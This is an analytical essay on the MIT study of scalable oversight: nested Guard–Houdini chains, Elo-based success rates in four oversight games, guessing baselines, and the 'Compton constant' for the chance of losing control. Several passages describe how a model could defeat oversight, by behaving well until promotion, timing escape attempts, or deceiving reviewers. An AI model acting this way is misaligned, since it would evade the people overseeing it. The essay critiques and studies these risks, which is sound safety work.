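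Each stage can also be modelled as a filter. Suppose that one candidate model in ten is unfaithful, that the Guard never rejects a faithful one, and that it catches an unfaithful one 76% of the time. If developers discard every model that fails and test another, about 2.6% of the models that pass will be unfaithful. Over five stages, the chance of promoting at least one unfaithful model is about 12%. The product formula gives a 75% chance of failure over the same five stages because it assumes that every model is an adversary.

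The filter's result also depends on unfaithful models misbehaving during the test. A model that behaves well until its promotion will always pass. If every unfaithful model did this, one promoted model in ten would be unfaithful, and the chance of at least one unfaithful model among five would rise to 41%. Better Guards wouldn't help, because there would be no misbehavior to catch during the test.

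A Guard's win also shows only that one attempt failed. If a Houdini can make ten independent attempts and the Guard stops each with probability 76%, the Guard stops all ten only 6% of the time. A stage in a real chain would therefore need a much higher success rate per attempt than a single game suggests, unless the Houdini is permanently removed the first time it is caught.

People at the bottom of the chain would have trouble noticing an unfaithful promotion. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each judge in a stack receives only what the previous one passes on, later judges can't have finer information than earlier ones. This result applies to reports that come back down the chain, so if one Guard leaves something out, nobody below can recover it from the report alone. It doesn't apply to the stages themselves, since every new Guard examines its own Houdini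 directly.

A direct test would need at least three models. The weakest would provide the verdicts used to train the second, which would then oversee the third. The researchers would separately check whether the second model reported everything it found. The games provide win rates for each pairing in such a chain, but they don't show whether the second model stays faithful as an overseer.

### Whether the intermediate models exist

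A chain also needs a suitable model at every step. Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps when inputs such as computation and research effort increase gradually. If that holds, developers should be able to build models at intermediate levels, but they may not build them, or may not finish aligning one model before training the next.

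An intermediate model can improve on a single stage from a wide range of positions. With slopes of 1, a gap of 400 points and an edge of 400, any model between 45 and 355 points above the starting Guard gives a better result. Neighboring models among the 14 in the MIT study are at most 46 points apart, much closer than a chain requires.

Time may be a tighter constraint. Shah and colleagues emphasize that continuity does not limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time, and they consider it plausible that automated research will greatly speed up progress. Capabilities could then advance several stages within months, while each new Guard would still need training and testing before it could oversee the next model.

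The formula leaves out the time each stage takes, so its optimum includes any extra stage that brings even a tiny gain. With a gap of 1,000 points and an edge of 800, oversight succeeds 24% of the time with one stage, 72% with two and 82% with three. Success peaks at 86% with six stages. A developer short of time would get most of the benefit from the first intermediate model and might reasonably stop after the second.

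## The published success rates and the probability of losing control

The study's most quoted numbers come from the MIT group's application of the staging calculation to its four oversight games. For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of equal stages, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* predicts that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The predicted rates are lower still for stronger systems. The revision barely changed the figures for Debate and Wargames, which were 51.4% and 9.8% in an earlier version.

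| Game | Success at 400 points | Guard's lead over the target, if one stage | Best number of stages as the gap widens | One-stage success of a Guard that guesses |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | +12 | Rises | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | −323 | Rises | About 47% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | −382 | Two in a middle range, then one | At least 50% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | −394 | Rises | Not defined |

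The third and last columns are calculated from the Elo formula and the rules, and don't appear in the paper. The paper plots the best number of stages at 400 points for each game, but doesn't state these numbers in its text.

The calculation assumes that every Guard and Houdini lies exactly on the fitted lines and that neither line levels off. The earlier version calls the results a lower bound because unevenly spaced stages might do better, but this is true only if the fitted lines are right.

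### The missing starting Guard

The paper specifies a gap of 400 points but not the starting point, so nobody can reproduce the four rates from its text alone. The group has released its code, which may include the starting point.

In Debate, the estimated success rate could depend heavily on which judge the published 51.7% describes. Suppose judges gain one domain Elo point for every general Elo point, debaters gain none, and there is one stage. If the 51.7% belongs to a judge at the bottom of the tested range, a judge at the top would win 84% of the time. If it belongs to a judge at the top, a judge at the bottom would win 18% of the time.

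In Backdoor Code, the predicted fall in oversight success from 50% to 10% happens among Houdinis that nobody has tested, whichever Guard the group used. The strongest Houdinis won no more than about half their games against the weakest Guards, so oversight still succeeded about half the time at the widest tested gap, 274 points. A success rate of 10% requires a Houdini at least 382 rating points above the Guard. Since the Guards' line is nearly flat, Houdini has to gain almost all of those points above 1,377, the general Elo of the strongest model in the study. With the weakest model as the starting Guard, the target is only 126 points above that level, and the Houdini slope would have to be about 3.0. The slope would have to be about 1.5 with a Guard of average strength and about 0.95 with the strongest Guard.

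The ranking of the three lower rates means little, because they span 71 rating points and an error of 0.25 in a Houdini slope would shift a single-stage prediction by 100 points at this gap. Debate's rate is clearly higher than the other three, but Debate is also the game in which a Guard can most obviously win without any skill.

### What guessing would achieve

A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, however capable the debaters are. The best chain in the MIT model succeeds 51.7% of the time, less than two percentage points better than the coin. This comparison holds even if the chain has several stages, because a judge with a coin could oversee the target directly. The individual stages might still be informative. Two stages that each succeed 72% of the time would both succeed about 52% of the time, compared with 25% if the judge tossed a coin at each stage.

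Villagers in Mafia do surprisingly well by chance too. In a game that starts at night, with random removals in the votes among five and then three players, their total chance is

$$\frac15+\frac45\cdot\frac13=\frac{7}{15}\approx 47\%$$

If the game started with a day, the first vote would be among six players and the second among four, giving the villagers a 37.5% chance of winning overall. These figures assume that the player removed is chosen at random. They would be somewhat lower if the villagers voted at random and the Mafia player voted last. In the final vote among three players, for example, the villagers would win a quarter of the time instead of a third.

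Both figures are far above the published 13.5%. They also conflict with the paper's remark that random players would almost never win any game except Debate. The remark is reasonable for a random Houdini in Backdoor Code, which would hardly ever write a working program. It is wrong for the villagers and for a code reviewer who decides by coin toss, who would catch half of all working backdoors and win whenever Houdini failed to produce one.

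A real Guard can do worse than chance, because a good liar can persuade villagers to remove the wrong player. A success rate of 13.5% in Mafia is therefore possible. But the Elo formula would predict such a rate at a wide enough gap whether or not stronger liars could do this, because its predicted success rate always approaches zero as Houdini's rating rises.

Educational testers have the same problem with multiple-choice exams, where even a candidate who knows nothing gets some answers right. They add a guessing parameter $c$, which changes the Elo formula to

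$$p=c+\frac{1-c}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

For Debate, $c$ would be 0.5. Inserting this value while keeping the old ratings would be a mistake, since the original fit already treats lucky guesses as skill. The ratings and the lines would have to be fitted again. An invented judge shows the effect. It wins 60% of debates at a gap of 100 points and 55% at a gap of 200, and both versions of the formula fit those two results exactly:

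| General gap | Success with no floor | Success with a floor of 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 200 | 55% | 55% |
| 300 | 50% | 52% |
| 400 | 45% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 50% |

The two versions start to give different results just where the MIT data end. A floor would barely change the published rate for Debate at 400 points, but it would prevent the decline at wider gaps. In Mafia, a floor of 47% would more than triple the published rate. It would also change the best number of stages, because a chain of two Guards who are guessing does worse than a single Guard who is guessing.

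Guessing is still not oversight, since a code reviewer who decides by coin toss rejects half of all good programs and can't explain why. The chance rates show how much of a published success rate a Guard could achieve without learning anything about the system it oversees. Because these rates differ, success rates are hard to compare across the four games. A 50% success rate shows no skill in Debate but would be a considerable achievement in a game where ignorant Guards always lose.

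### How nearly flat lines can still favor more stages

According to the earlier version of the paper, the best number of stages keeps rising with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. This looks odd for Debate and Wargames, because the group describes their Houdini lines as constant or mostly constant. If a Houdini line is exactly flat, extra stages can't help, since the first stage is as hard as facing the target directly.

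The fitted Houdini slopes must therefore be positive if the charted numbers of stages rise. They can still be very small if the Guard slope is steep or the gap is wide. The next table gives the smallest Houdini slope at which two stages beat one when the intermediate model is halfway up the gap.

| Guard slope | Gap of 400, one stage succeeds 50% | Gap of 400, one stage succeeds 9.4% | Gap of 1,000, one stage succeeds 50% |
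|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.54 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.0001 |

A line with a slope of 0.04 rises by 11 points over the whole range of tested models, and a reader could not tell it from a flat line on a chart with 14 scattered points. So the two descriptions are compatible. For Wargames, the third column suggests that a single stage was best at 400 points unless the Guard slope was very steep.

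A nearly flat Houdini line would also mean that the low published success rate in Wargames comes almost entirely from the game, in which escapes were common whichever models played, rather than from the capability gap. If Houdini's slope were 0.1 and one stage were best, the Guard that succeeds 9.4% of the time at a gap of 400 would succeed only 11.5% of the time against a Houdini of its own general Elo.

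In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the group finds a range of gaps in which two stages are best, which the earlier version calls a "Goldilocks zone". The group attributes this to Houdini's line, which starts lower than Guard's but is steeper. Guards have the advantage at low levels of general Elo, and an extra stage can use it. At high levels, Houdinis have overtaken them, so a longer chain passes through levels where every Guard is more likely to lose than to win.

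With invented slopes of 0.2 for the Guard and 1.7 for Houdini, and a starting edge of 750 points, the two-stage zone covers gaps from about 415 to 735 points. The second stage adds very little inside the zone. At a gap of 550 points, it raises the success rate from 25.6% to 26.8%, which is about the largest gain in the range. Small errors in the slopes would move or remove the zone, so this result isn't a good reason for a developer to choose two stages for a real system.

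### The Compton constant

The MIT group considers its games simple and says the most important next step is to try more realistic ones. It suggests reinforcement learning from human feedback, supervised fine-tuning and AI control environments, which test safeguards against models that may be working against their developers. The group argues that in such settings the method would estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, which it calls the Compton constant. The earlier version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* says the "win probability" would be this estimate, but it calculates the Guard's chance of winning, so the estimate would have to be one minus that.

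The Compton constant is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story that the paper calls apocryphal, he and his colleagues estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and he supported the Trinity test of July 1945 because the chance was low enough. The paper puts the estimate at less than $3\times10^{-5}$, or about 1 in 33,000. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, retelling a *Guardian* report, gives slightly less than 1 in 3 million. These figures differ by a factor of about 90, so the original estimate is poorly established.

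A single probability doesn't cover a danger that recurs. The group therefore also considers trials of nested oversight that take place at regular intervals $\tau$, where one failure means permanent loss of control. If $p$ is the Compton constant, the chance of still being in control at time $t$ is

$$P(t)=(1-p)^{t/\tau}$$

and this chance falls to one half after

$$t_{1/2}=\tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

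The group calls this time the control half-life. The earlier version has a minus sign in the exponent of the first formula and omits the logarithm from the denominator of the second. Both look like mistakes, since the minus sign would make control more likely as time passed.

| Failure probability per trial | Trials until control is even odds | Chance of control after 100 trials |
|---:|---:|---:|
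| 90.6% (Wargames) | 0.3 | Practically zero |
| 48.3% (Debate) | 1.05 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 99% |

A failure probability of 1% gives a half-life of almost six years with one trial a month, or about ten weeks with one a day. To keep the half-life above a century with monthly trials, the failure probability would have to be below about 1 in 1,700. The interval $\tau$ therefore matters as much as $p$ when both are small, and the group points out that policy and system design may be able to make risky trials much rarer. This is a useful addition to the method because a developer can reduce the number of dangerous situations without knowing how to win any of them.

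The formula assumes that $p$ is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. If $p is constant but unknown, using its average gives the wrong half-life. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, an average of 1%. The chance of keeping control through 100 trials is then 53%, against 37% in the table, because control usually survives if $p$ is 0.1%. An adversary could also treat trials differently. A system that behaves well for 68 trials and makes its attempt in the 69th, when it has the best chance, does not have a half-life in this sense, and a long clean record would provide little evidence about its later behavior.

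### How Tegmark and others used the numbers

Tegmark discussed the idea in the press in 2025. According to News Sniffer's copy of the *Guardian* report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he made calculations like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that companies building superintelligence must calculate the Compton constant because it's "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He also argued that if several companies calculated it by an agreed method, the result would create political pressure to act on safety.

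The 90% figure resembles the failure rates in Backdoor Code (90.0%) and Wargames (90.6%) at a 400-point gap, and it may come from them. However, the paper leaves estimating the real probability to future work because its games are too simple. The press reports also describe a different event from the paper's constant, which is the probability that AI escapes human control. News Sniffer reports the 90% as the probability that an advanced AI would pose an existential threat, and PC Gamer's wording is "could pose its own threat". A system could pose a threat without escaping, or escape without threatening anyone's existence, so people who disagree about such a percentage may have different events in mind.

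Other readers found the same results encouraging. Jack Clark called them "slightly reassuring" in *Import AI 411*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, because they gave scalable oversight a chance of working. He had seen the earlier abstract's statement that success was below 52% at a gap of 400 points, which did not give separate rates for the four games. A reader could easily take 52% as typical of the games, although the rates for three of the four were below 14%.

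Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also suggested that even a "dumb" guard could supervise a genius if it could take, say, 100 actions for each one the genius takes. The idea is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The Elo model has no variable for the number of actions, and none of the games varied the ratio of one player's actions to the other's. An experimenter could test it in Wargames by giving the monitor 50 actions a month and Houdini five. The same issue of the newsletter reported that developers had gamed the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, but didn't mention that the oversight study uses Arena scores to measure capability gaps.

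A summary of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* on the website of IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics research, says of the four games: "Debate looks workable. The other three do not." But if a judge who hears nothing can win 50% of the time by guessing, Debate's 51.7% success rate is no reason to call it workable. The summary also describes Wargames as a simulation of military escalation, whereas in the game an AI system tries to escape from its developer. The summary is right that success rates around 10% are far short of the safety goals in aviation or nuclear power.

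The group's own summary on LessWrong received little attention, with 39 points and one comment listed on GreaterWrong. The commenter asked whether debate is limited by how well the model, apparently meaning the judge, resists deception. In the Debate game it is, since a judge's rating partly measures that resistance. The question also applies to the chain, where each judge would have to resist deception by a more capable system than the previous judge faced.

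### From lost games to lost control

Even an accurate failure rate from a realistic game would be only one factor in the probability of losing control. In its simplest form, for a single attempt,

$$P(\text{loss})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{oversight fails}\mid\text{attempt})\times P(\text{permanent}\mid\text{failure})$$

The games measure only the middle factor. The first is 1 because the experimenters instruct Houdini to defeat oversight, and the last is unmeasured because each game ends when Houdini wins. Suppose one system in ten would make a serious attempt and one failure in five would be beyond repair. The chance of losing control is then 1.8% with the 90.6% failure rate in Wargames and 1.0% with the 48.3% rate in Debate. Using the Wargames rate instead of the Debate rate roughly doubles the result, while the two assumed values together reduce it by a factor of 50.

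Correcting for those factors would lower the estimate, but accounting for other omissions would raise it. A system may make many attempts, as the half-life formula allows, many copies may run at once, and an organization may fail to use the oversight it has. Most systems would also have several layers of protection, which would lower the estimate. For example, access controls might still stop a Houdini that deceives a code reviewer. But multiplying the layers' failure rates would be justified only if the layers failed independently, which is doubtful because models share weaknesses.

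The middle factor also depends on several conditions. The task in the game has to resemble the task that matters, the Houdini has to try as hard as a real adversary, and the curves have to extend to systems outside the tested range. In a nested chain, every model that passes has to become a faithful overseer. The group acknowledges several of these limits.

The paper argues that estimating the probability of losing control is still worthwhile, first because experts disagree so widely. By its account, Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton consider losing control the default outcome, Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible, and Dario Amodei puts it at 10% to 20%. The paper adds that people may get only one chance to control the first superhuman systems, so any progress toward an estimate is valuable. This argument has some merit. A developer that releases a powerful system has already accepted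 some probability of failure, even if it never wrote one down. Writing that probability as a product of factors at least lets outsiders see which assumptions they should challenge.

The main argument against giving such a number is that people repeat it without its assumptions. Tegmark's 90% and IAIFI's "workable" both circulated without them within a year or so of the study. A low number would be more dangerous than a high one because people could use it to justify going ahead, as Compton's estimate helped the Trinity test go ahead. Physicists could at least base such an estimate on reactions they understood fairly well, whereas an Elo estimate for a superhuman system relies on extending a straight line fitted to the scores of much weaker models.

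Companies that calculated their own constants would also choose their own games. In one study, almost the same models produced failure rates between 48.3% and 90.6% depending on the game, and a company could lower its rate further by letting the Guard flag everything. Tegmark's proposal for an agreed method would help, especially if outsiders chose and ran the games. It would make the companies' figures comparable, although they could all still be wrong by the same amount.

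For now, the method is better suited to comparing two versions of an oversight system in the same game. A new reviewer that cuts Houdini's win rate from 10% to 5% at the same false alarm rate is an improvement, whatever the true probability of losing control. The earlier version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns, in discussing Backdoor Code, that an error rate below 1% could still be disastrous if the model were editing code critical to national security.
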